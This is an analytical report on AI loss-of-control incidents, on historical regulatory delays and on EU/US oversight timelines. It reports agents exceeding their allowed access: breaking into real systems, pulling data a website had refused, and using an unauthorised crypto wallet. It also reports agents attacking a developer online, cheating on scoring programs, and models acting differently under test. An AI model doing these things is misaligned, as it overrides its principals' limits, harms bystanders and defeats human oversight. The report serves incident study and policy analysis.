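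AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July. But the agents had been active since 25 July, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, so the 8% of runs that went wrong is a poor estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

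In the third incident, in June 2026, an internal OpenAI model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first refused its request. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical. A second AI model grading the work marked some of the responses correct. OpenAI classed the case as critical, although figures on beds are presumably much less sensitive than patients' records.

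None of the people affected in these cases had chosen to use the AI system involved. Shambaugh and the developer in the UK test had to deal with strangers' agents, and the government website belonged to an organisation that may not use AI agents.

### How many reports are mistakes

Some of the reports on X may be fake, exaggerated or mistaken. For example, a user may call it sabotage when an agent misunderstands its instructions and deletes the wrong folder. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some of these reports probably remain in their data. They told the scoring model to treat a case as an ordinary error if in doubt, to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain, and to mark down jokes and advertising. They also compared its scores for 52 posts with those of two human experts. The model's agreement with the experts' joint score was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the two experts,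 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The comparison shows that the model's assessments of posts are similar to those of experts, but it can't show that the posts are true, since a good fake could fool the experts too. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. Excluding all of those would still leave 182 incidents in five months, of which 30 scored 7 or more.

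The researchers compare their count to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Any one report may be wrong, but a sudden rise in reports about one drug is a good reason to investigate it. The comparison is a reasonable argument for watching for trends and spikes, but a weaker one for relying on the total.

They also concede that the most damaging incidents are often the hardest to classify. In one, a coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' submitted work. In another, an agent at Amazon's cloud business decided to delete and rebuild part of a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Both agents may simply have misunderstood their instructions or failed to foresee the consequences. The matplotlib case is better evidence of an alignment failure, because publishing an attack on someone takes several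 deliberate steps, but it did much less damage.

Investigators can also mistake an alignment failure for an error. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. One model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much the same when researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

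### Different records, different sectors

The sector that seems to have the most trouble with AI depends on which record a researcher consults. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July 2026. The Observatory counted 464 in June and July alone, all of a single kind. In MIT's classification of the database, tools for generating images, video or voices account for around half of the reported incidents, and the share involving fraud and manipulation rose from 2021 to 2025. Most of these cases are probably misuse by people, and a coding agent that disobeys its user rarely makes the news, so a reader of the database could wrongly conclude that AI goes wrong mainly in media and scams.

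Official labels don't settle which sectors were affected either. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) files the Observatory's entire July count as one entry, under "digital security" and "government, security, and defence". An AI system wrote the entry, and the labels would reveal little about whether hospitals or shops had been affected.

The AI companies have the most detailed records but publish little of them. OpenAI released six reports in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and had described 19 incidents by the middle of October. The news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Many of those may turn out to be trivial, but the public has seen only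 a tiny part of what the companies are examining.

After finding a fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. Its disclosure is unusual because it includes a total to compare the failures with. But the transcripts came from training and tests, and Anthropic searched for one type of failure, so the result doesn't show how often Claude fails for customers.

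### Where failures occur, where people notice them and where they do serious harm

New kinds of alignment failure probably occur first inside AI laboratories. Their staff run the newest models months before anyone else, in huge numbers, and often without the safeguards customers get. But the laboratories have sometimes been slow to notice. Anthropic's fourth break-in took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company released the finished model in February and discovered the incident in August. In another of OpenAI's cases, a model made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers hadn't given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

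People outside the laboratories often notice failures sooner, especially in software. Shambaugh could read the blog post about himself as soon as it was published, and a developer whose files have vanished usually finds out the same day. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed to find unknown failures from how users respond to a model. The method should work well where users can tell that something is wrong, but it would be much less useful where a patient cannot know that an AI system left a test result out of a summary.

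It is harder to say where alignment failures first did serious harm. The gravest case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues discuss comes from a lawsuit, which alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged a vulnerable man's paranoid beliefs before he killed another person and himself. The claim is unproven, and even if it is right, the chatbot may not have been pursuing any aim of its own. A list of sectors would leave out cases like this, which involve people using AI at home rather than in software or any other industry.

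A hypothetical example shows how these three rankings can differ. It multiplies exposure by the failure rate and the chance of a report. Suppose agents in a country's software firms take a million actions a week, agents in its hospitals take 20,000, and an action in a hospital is five times as likely to go wrong.

| | Software | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions per week | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
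| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Failures per week | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that someone reports a failure | 5% | 1% |
| Reports per week | 5 | 0.1 |
| Share of failures that do serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Serious harms per week | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Software produces 50 times as many reports as hospitals, even though its failure rate is a fifth of theirs. But hospitals have five times as many serious harms. On average, an agent seriously harms a patient every two weeks, while hospital staff report a failure once every ten weeks. A regulator who waited for reports from hospitals could therefore expect about one report for every five patients seriously harmed.

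In the example, a serious failure is no more likely to be reported than a minor one, which is pessimistic. In practice, a death usually prompts more questions than a misfiled letter. But very sick patients often die without any mistake, so a hospital may blame the illness when an AI system was at fault.

The same arithmetic applies to the real 4.9-fold increase in reports. If the number of agent actions doubled between October and March, and people became 1.7 times as likely to report a failure, reports would rise 3.4-fold with no change in how models behave. The failure rate would have to rise by only about 44% to account for the rest. If agent actions had tripled instead, the failure rate wouldn't have to rise at all. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they can't separate these causes because they don't know how many interactions went well.

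The reports also don't show that agents fail more often in software than elsewhere. Software accounted for nearly half of agent actions among Anthropic's customers, so developers would supply a large share of the reports even if every sector had the same failure rate. Developers also tend to post on X, which could easily raise their share to more than half.

### When a failure in one sector warns another

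A failure in the software sector is a useful warning to other sectors if the model itself caused it, because products in many industries run on models from the same few companies. The UK test is evidence that models do cause some failures. AISI tested seven models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Unless AISI ran those two models far more often than the others, the behaviour probably had more to do with the model than with the exercise.

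The same tendencies can appear in very different work. Anthropic attributes the break-ins by its models to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning that justifies carrying on. It had already seen similar reasoning in a business simulation, where Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. A bank therefore has reason to read reports about hacking tests, even if it would never ask an AI system to hack anything.

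Some misbehavior may come from training. According to Forlini, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had been rewarded for cheating because the programs that scored their work didn't detect it. If so, customers in any sector who used the same model would get the same tendency to cheat.

Switching to another supplier might not help if the leading laboratories have all crossed a similar threshold of capability. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, raises the question of whether they have. It places three incidents from the summer at level 2 on a scale of loss of control. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines level 2 as isolated incidents or several research findings that point the same way. Level 3 requires consistent patterns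 across different deployments or uses, which would be much stronger evidence that a failure in one sector will recur in others.

Other failures depend on what an agent can do and what people ask of it. An agent that can only look up patients' records can't delete them, so a hospital that uses one can learn little from reports of deleted databases. A greater risk for the hospital is that the agent leaves an allergy out of a summary, and incidents involving coding agents include few examples of that kind of error. Anthropic believes that the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are in place. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is sound for the hacking itself. It is less convincing for recklessness, since many ordinary jobs also put an agent under pressure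 to finish.

Specialised training may give agents in different sectors different faults. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found many coding agents that tried to deploy code when their instructions forbade it. They suggest that training a model to code may have given it an implicit goal of coding, and that models trained for other specialities could acquire goals of their own. This is only a hypothesis, and a model that had forgotten an instruction would behave the same way. If the hypothesis is right, a hospital billing agent might be prone to submit claims it had been told to hold back, and reports from software firms would give only a rough idea of what to expect in other sectors.

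Warnings also go out of date as models change. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A sector that adopts AI late may get models in which developers have already reduced the faults early users found. But it only benefits if it keeps its products up to date, and many health organisations kept the old version of Epic's sepsis tool for years.

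A clean record is weak evidence of safety in a sector with few agents. If a hospital's agent completes 1,000 actions without a failure, the rule of three lets the hospital be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 333. In the invented example the true rate was 1 in 2,000, so a trial of that size would have a 61% chance of finding no failures. Software firms' agents take enough actions to reveal rare faults, so their reports are useful to hospitals even though the work is very different.

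Bad behaviour might also spread directly between agents, if one sees another get away with cheating and does the same. Eastern Eye reported that hundreds of agents recently collaborated in a hacking campaign against a software repository. That suggests agents can act together, but not that they pick up habits from one another. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its own four incidents, each of which involved a copy of Claude working alone.

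AI agents from different firms have had limited contact so far. If a hospital's purchasing agent begins to deal with suppliers' agents every day, it could adopt bad behavior from them before anyone at the hospital has read a report about it.

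## How long safety rules took to follow new technologies

Steamboat boilers had been killing Americans for 36 years before Congress passed an effective safety law. Regulators took five weeks to adopt an effective rule after the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. Both periods are counted from the first serious harm to the first rule that was enforced and plausibly reduced that harm. If AI spreads through a sector too quickly for such rules to keep up, people there will depend on it without their protection.

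### Steamboat boilers

In 1816 a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Washington* on the Ohio River and killed about a dozen people. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and five other states followed. But Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes that these laws covered only travel within each state, so they did little about boats that crossed state lines.

Congress mostly reacted to single disasters. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how an explosion near Memphis in 1830, which killed about 60 people, led the government to pay for research into why boilers burst. Experimenters from Philadelphia's Franklin Institute blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water turned into explosive hydrogen. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people,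 and Congress passed the first federal safety law that year.

The 1838 Act required inspections twice a year but didn't say what inspectors should check. The U.S. Congress barred people with a stake in making engines or boilers from serving as inspectors, but an inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and even a careful inspection revealed little about whether a boiler would burst.

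In 1852 Congress passed an act creating a publicly funded federal inspection service for steamboats. Once a year, inspectors had to test each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which exposes a weak boiler without risking a steam explosion. The act also capped working pressure, required a safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and let inspectors license engineers.

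The table gives average yearly rates on the western rivers, calculated from Langlois and colleagues' estimates. It leaves out 1838 because the law changed during that year.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, no federal law | 35 | 272 |
| 1839–1852, under the 1838 Act | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 Act | 2 | 28 |

Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, and once Langlois and colleagues allow for that trend, they find no detectable effect from the 1838 Act, so there is little reason to credit it with the first big drop. They do find an effect from the 1852 Act. Explosions per mile from 1853 to 1860 averaged 63% below what the earlier trend implied, although the difference shrank from 77% in the first year to 42% in the last.

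Even that may overstate the law's effect, because around 1850 boat owners were also adopting pumps that kept boilers full while a boat waited at the dock, where most explosions happened.

Deaths from boiler explosions on these rivers rose from about 100 in 1835 to about 238 in 1852, because travel grew fivefold while the death rate per mile only halved. An encyclopedia article, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, gives a much higher toll of over 700 deaths from seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the Act. That is hard to reconcile with these estimates unless many of the deaths happened on other waters. Either way, voters saw more disasters while engineers could truthfully say that boilers were improving. The same could happen with AI agents if their failure rate falls more slowly than their use grows.

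### Electrical wiring

Insurers made rules to prevent fires from electric lights before lawmakers did. In the early 1880s, insurers counted 23 fires in six months among 65 New England textile mills that had installed electric arc lamps. New York's fire insurers published wiring rules in 1881, a year before the city's first central power station opened.

Other insurers and trade bodies wrote their own rules, and by 1895 the United States had five competing codes, so an electrician who followed one could break another. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers met in 1896 to combine them and published the National Electrical Code in 1897. Insurers had also sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair. The next year he opened a laboratory that tested electrical products for insurers and later became Underwriters Laboratories.

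Cities gradually wrote the electrical code into law, but insurers could already refuse to cover a badly wired mill, and they had a reason to act early because they paid for the fires. No one can calculate how many fires the code prevented, because reliable national fire statistics began much later.

### Cars

In September 1899 a taxi in New York struck Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar, and he became the first American known to have been killed by a car. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act 67 years later, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. States had long set speed limits and licensed drivers, but until then no federal agency could set safety standards for the design of cars sold to the public.

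Most of the improvement in safety came before the Act. Deaths fell from 18.2 per 100 million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s to 5.5 in 1967, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. The rate fell only 8% in the last ten of those years, then 39% in the next ten, after federal standards required seat belts in new cars from 1968. The law probably contributed to that drop, but so did the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour that Congress imposed in 1974.

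The technology for safer cars was available by the 1950s, when some American manufacturers sold seat belts as an option, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. The harder problem was that carmakers and many safety campaigners blamed drivers for crashes, so they put their effort into education and policing. The lawyer Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that a car's design could decide whether its driver survived a crash. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and the resulting scandal helped get the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act through Congress in 1966.

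### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, approved new circuit breakers, which required exchanges to pause trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

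The SEC acted before it knew what had happened. Its staff and another regulator did not publish their main account of the crash until 30 September. The SEC could act without one because a pause in trading limits the damage whatever starts the fall. Improving its ability to find the cause of a future crash took far longer. In 2012 it required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a shared record of every order, but exchanges did not start reporting to it until 2018, and brokers not until 2020.

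The figure of five weeks also depends on the starting date. Computerised selling had contributed to the crash of October 1987, and exchanges introduced market-wide trading pauses a year later. The fall in 2010 wasn't deep enough to trigger them. Investors therefore waited more than 22 years after the 1987 crash for protection against a sudden collapse in a single share.

### What separated decades from weeks

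| | Boilers | Wiring | Cars | Flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | 1816 | About 1881 | 1899 | May 2010 |
| Effective rules | 1852 | 1897 | 1966 | June 2010 |
| Interval | 36 years | 16 years | 67 years | 5 weeks |
| Did someone already have authority? | No | Insurers could refuse cover | Not over car design | Yes |
| Was the cause agreed? | No | Mostly | Most people blamed drivers | No |
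| Was a remedy ready? | By the late 1830s | Yes | By the 1950s | Yes |
| Did private bodies act first? | Hardly | Yes | Hardly | Exchanges worked with the SEC |

The clearest difference between the fast case and the slow ones is whether a regulator already had the authority to act. The SEC could approve a rule on its own. Before Congress could regulate boilers or cars, its members had to argue over whether the federal government should interfere at all, and then set up an agency to do it.

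Safety rules could be slow to arrive even when a remedy was known or the harm was visible. Carmakers knew how to fit seat belts for years before anyone required them. Steamboat explosions were obvious, but people disagreed about whether to blame the boiler, its maker or a drunken engineer. When one party clearly bore the cost, as insurers did with fires, it acted without waiting for agreement on whom to blame.

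When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the developer can blame the user's instructions, much as carmakers blamed drivers. AI also lacks an equivalent of the 1852 pressure test. Inspectors could load a boiler beyond its normal working pressure and trust the result, but some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. The closest parallel to a circuit breaker is an order to suspend an agent or withdraw a model. Like a trading pause, the order could limit the damage before anyone understood the fault, but someone must have the authority to give it.

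Four histories are too few to support a formula, and all four are famous cases in which effective rules eventually arrived. They don't cover hazards that nobody brought under control or that people fixed quietly. The machines also changed slowly. The western steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, so when Congress regulated it in 1852, the design was more than ten years old. Lawmakers who took that long over AI would be writing rules for systems that nobody used any more.

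### Europe's timetable

AI changed while the European Union was writing its AI Act. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament researchers keep up to date, records that the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main obligations were due to start later.

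In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, including requirements to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

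One reason for the delay was that companies had no technical standards to follow. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave the EU more time (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

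The new dates also exempt most systems already in use. A bank could install a credit-scoring system in November 2027, and the high-risk rules would not apply to it until someone significantly changed its design. The exemption for public authorities ends in August 2030.

On paper, Europe's reporting deadlines are much faster than anything in the four histories. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to AI CERTs, a training company, the Commission's draft guidance gives providers 15 days in most cases, ten if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the law firm Freshfields. So officials should act within 17 days after a provider learns of a death. But these deadlines don't help if nobody connects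 a patient's death with an AI system.

The reporting duty in Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but it probably covers very little until December 2027 because the Regulation postpones the rules that define a high-risk system.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report. The EU's code of practice for these models sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, warns that companies may not have to report future incidents. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which parts of the EU they had affected,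 according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### America's timetable

The American government has set earlier dates, but they are voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe. It had no deadlines until a meeting in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports what each company then agreed to do:

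- By 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord went from signature to its first deadline in about three months, while Europe will have taken more than six years to go from a proposal to working rules for high-risk uses. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies will hire them. Steamboat owners paid their own inspectors under the 1838 Act, and that arrangement failed even though inspection was compulsory. The accord's auditors could do better if they had clear standards and were free to publish their findings.

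Congress has yet to pass a law on the most capable models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Legislators have disagreed over whether federal rules should replace state rules. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

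By December the three main proposals were Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

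Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, which would add further delay. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029.

### Which sectors already have a regulator

Medicine, aviation and finance have agencies that could respond to a dangerous AI system without waiting for a new law. The table compares the powers of US agencies unless otherwise noted.

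| Sector | Who could act now | Main gap for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The FDA can order a recall and requires device makers to report deaths | General chatbots and some hospital software fall outside device rules |
| Aviation | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft | Few; it certifies aircraft software before use |
| Finance | The SEC and bank supervisors can halt trading or order changes at a bank | Supervisors may not know which models firms use |
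| Software development | No agency licenses or inspects most software | Agents can change live systems without outside review |
| AI laboratories | No federal regulator; the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models | Models that companies use only internally |

Regulators can respond slowly even when they have the authority to act fast. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after flight-control software, responding to a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down against the pilots' commands. The FAA could have grounded the model, but instead it told airlines to remind pilots how to handle the fault. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the model three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

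Europe's postponement partly follows the same division between sectors. The Regulation leaves AI in aircraft and machinery mainly to existing laws on those products, and requires the Commission to add equivalent protections to the machinery rules by August 2028. No comparable product law covers an agent that writes code for a software firm.

Regulators have the least power over software development and AI laboratories, where agents are most active. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, which gives officials information but no power to approve a model or suspend its use. When a coding agent introduces a fault into hospital software, the FDA may be able to act against the software if it counts as a medical device, but it has no authority over the agent or the other companies whose code the agent is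 changing.

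## How much time uneven adoption gives to oversight

Suppose that a coding agent at a software firm turns off a monitoring program because the program is slowing it down. Hospitals don't yet let agents change drug orders, so they seem to have time to learn from the incident. How much time they really have depends on when they will start and how quickly they can respond:

time to spare = (H − W) − (detect + agree + act)

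W is the date of the first visible warning in any sector. H is the date when the sector in question first relies on AI for work where a failure could do serious harm. The second bracket is the time people need to recognise that the warning applies to them, agree on a response and carry it out. If the result is negative, high-stakes use begins before the protection is ready.

The table applies the formula to three sectors, using invented figures in months. High-stakes use here means agents that change live software, change drug orders, or turn power grid equipment on or off.

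| | Software | Hospitals | Power grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| From warning to high-stakes use | 0 | 36 | 84 |
| Detect | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Agree | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| Act | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| Time to spare | −6 | −6 | +18 |

Hospitals start three years after software firms, but their protection is just as late because they take seven times as long to respond. Only the grid operators are ready in time, but if better products halved the wait before high-stakes use, they and the hospitals would both be 24 months late.

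Adoption statistics can make H look later than it is, because they often show when half of a sector uses AI rather than when the first hospital does. H can also arrive without any official decision, as when some British general practitioners began asking chatbots for diagnostic suggestions. Warnings can also come late. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models.

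A partial response can be much faster than a full one, as with the trading pauses that followed the flash crash. A hospital could withdraw an agent's access to drug orders in an afternoon, even if it needed three years to agree on rules for restoring it.

### When the warning concerns an old model

A hospital that starts late will probably install the newest model. If developers release a new generation every six months and the software incident involved generation 1, a hospital that starts in month 36 gets generation 7. Developers may have removed the fault by then. If each generation halved the fault's frequency, it would be 1/64 as common in generation 7 as in generation 1.

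But generation 7 may have faults that generation 1 never had. If each new generation has a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of the six later generations does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. People may first see such a fault only weeks before the hospital installs the model, in which case three years of watching software firms would help very little. Newer models are also better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a clean test result may be less reassuring for generation 7 than for generation 1.

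The hospital could instead choose a model that other sectors have already used for a year. The hospital would give up some accuracy, and the supplier might stop fixing the older model's security problems or withdraw it.

### Adaptation buffers

A sector that hasn't adopted AI still has to prepare for criminals who use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. She defines it as the period between when the most advanced models gain a dangerous capability and when almost anyone can get it. During this period, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

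Buffers end because matching any fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper, even though training the best model gets more expensive every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that governments can't keep a dangerous capability scarce forever and should use the buffer to prepare, for example by helping utilities improve their computer security or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. They can also lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the capability or forecasting it earlier.

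Recent measurements suggest that buffers last months rather than years. They compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The July 2026 tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* included GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Each attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

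The table adds findings from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Date | What open models had to match | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | General performance, using one gaming graphics card | 6–12 |
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4–7 |
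| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 |

It isn't clear whether buffers are shrinking. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap in hacking has narrowed. But the general gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so public tests may make the buffer look shorter than it is. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the small models that run on a gaming graphics card.

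Defenders may have far less time to deal with a particular security flaw. Developers of the Firefox browser publish their fixes before they ship them, so an attacker with a capable model can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each.

The adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, depends largely on computing costs and developers' release decisions. A hospital's adoption lag also depends on its staff, its budget and the law. A hospital might be three years away from letting agents change drug orders but only five months away from facing criminals with an open model as good at hacking as today's best closed one. Slow adoption gives the hospital time to prepare for failures by its own agents,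 but it will also be slow to install new defences against those criminals. A critic of open releases argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Toner applies the idea only to misuse. She is much less confident that gradual adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

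### What to do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for using whatever time there is. It divides the path to harm into five stages: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on development and release act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three through measures called avoidance, defence and remedy.

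Avoidance makes a dangerous use less likely, defence keeps the use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. A hospital that uses an agent to handle drug orders could stop it from changing doses (avoidance), have a pharmacist check its orders against patients' records (defence) and keep backup records that staff can restore (remedy). These measures take different amounts of time to arrange, so a hospital may be late with one and early with another.

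The framework also covers loss of control, which Toner's buffer does not. Bernardi and colleagues consider what might happen if companies, governments and armies gradually handed important decisions to AI because it seemed more efficient. Their suggestions include keeping AI out of some of these decisions until it has proved trustworthy, auditing its decisions before anyone acts on them, and removing systems from their roles if they cause harm. They don't assess how well any of these would work.

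Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result. These steps correspond roughly to detecting, agreeing and acting in the formula, and a society that is good at them needs less warning. But understanding a danger doesn't guarantee a fast response. They point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. They expect AI to be harder to adapt to, because it often causes harm less directly.

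### Two models with opposed advice

Economists disagree about whether a society that is still learning about AI's harms should slow adoption or speed it up. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for slowing it in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors using it won't be able to switch back.

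Nobody knows in advance whether there will be a disaster, but each quiet year makes one less likely. In the main example, the chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. In simplified form, a sector should switch when:

gain from switching now > (chance of disaster now) × (chance of being stuck) × (loss if stuck)

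The least dangerous sectors pass this test first, and the others follow as the chance of disaster falls. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, then by their equation about 3% of sectors should have switched by year 20, 29% by year 30 and 78% by year 40.

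If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and waiting a few years means giving up little compared with the larger gains that lie ahead. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Unregulated firms switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A single tax on AI use would slow every sector but couldn't change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman favour taxes that vary by sector. Where that is impractical, they suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They present the 40- and 60-year figures as illustrations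 and stress how uncertain the inputs are.

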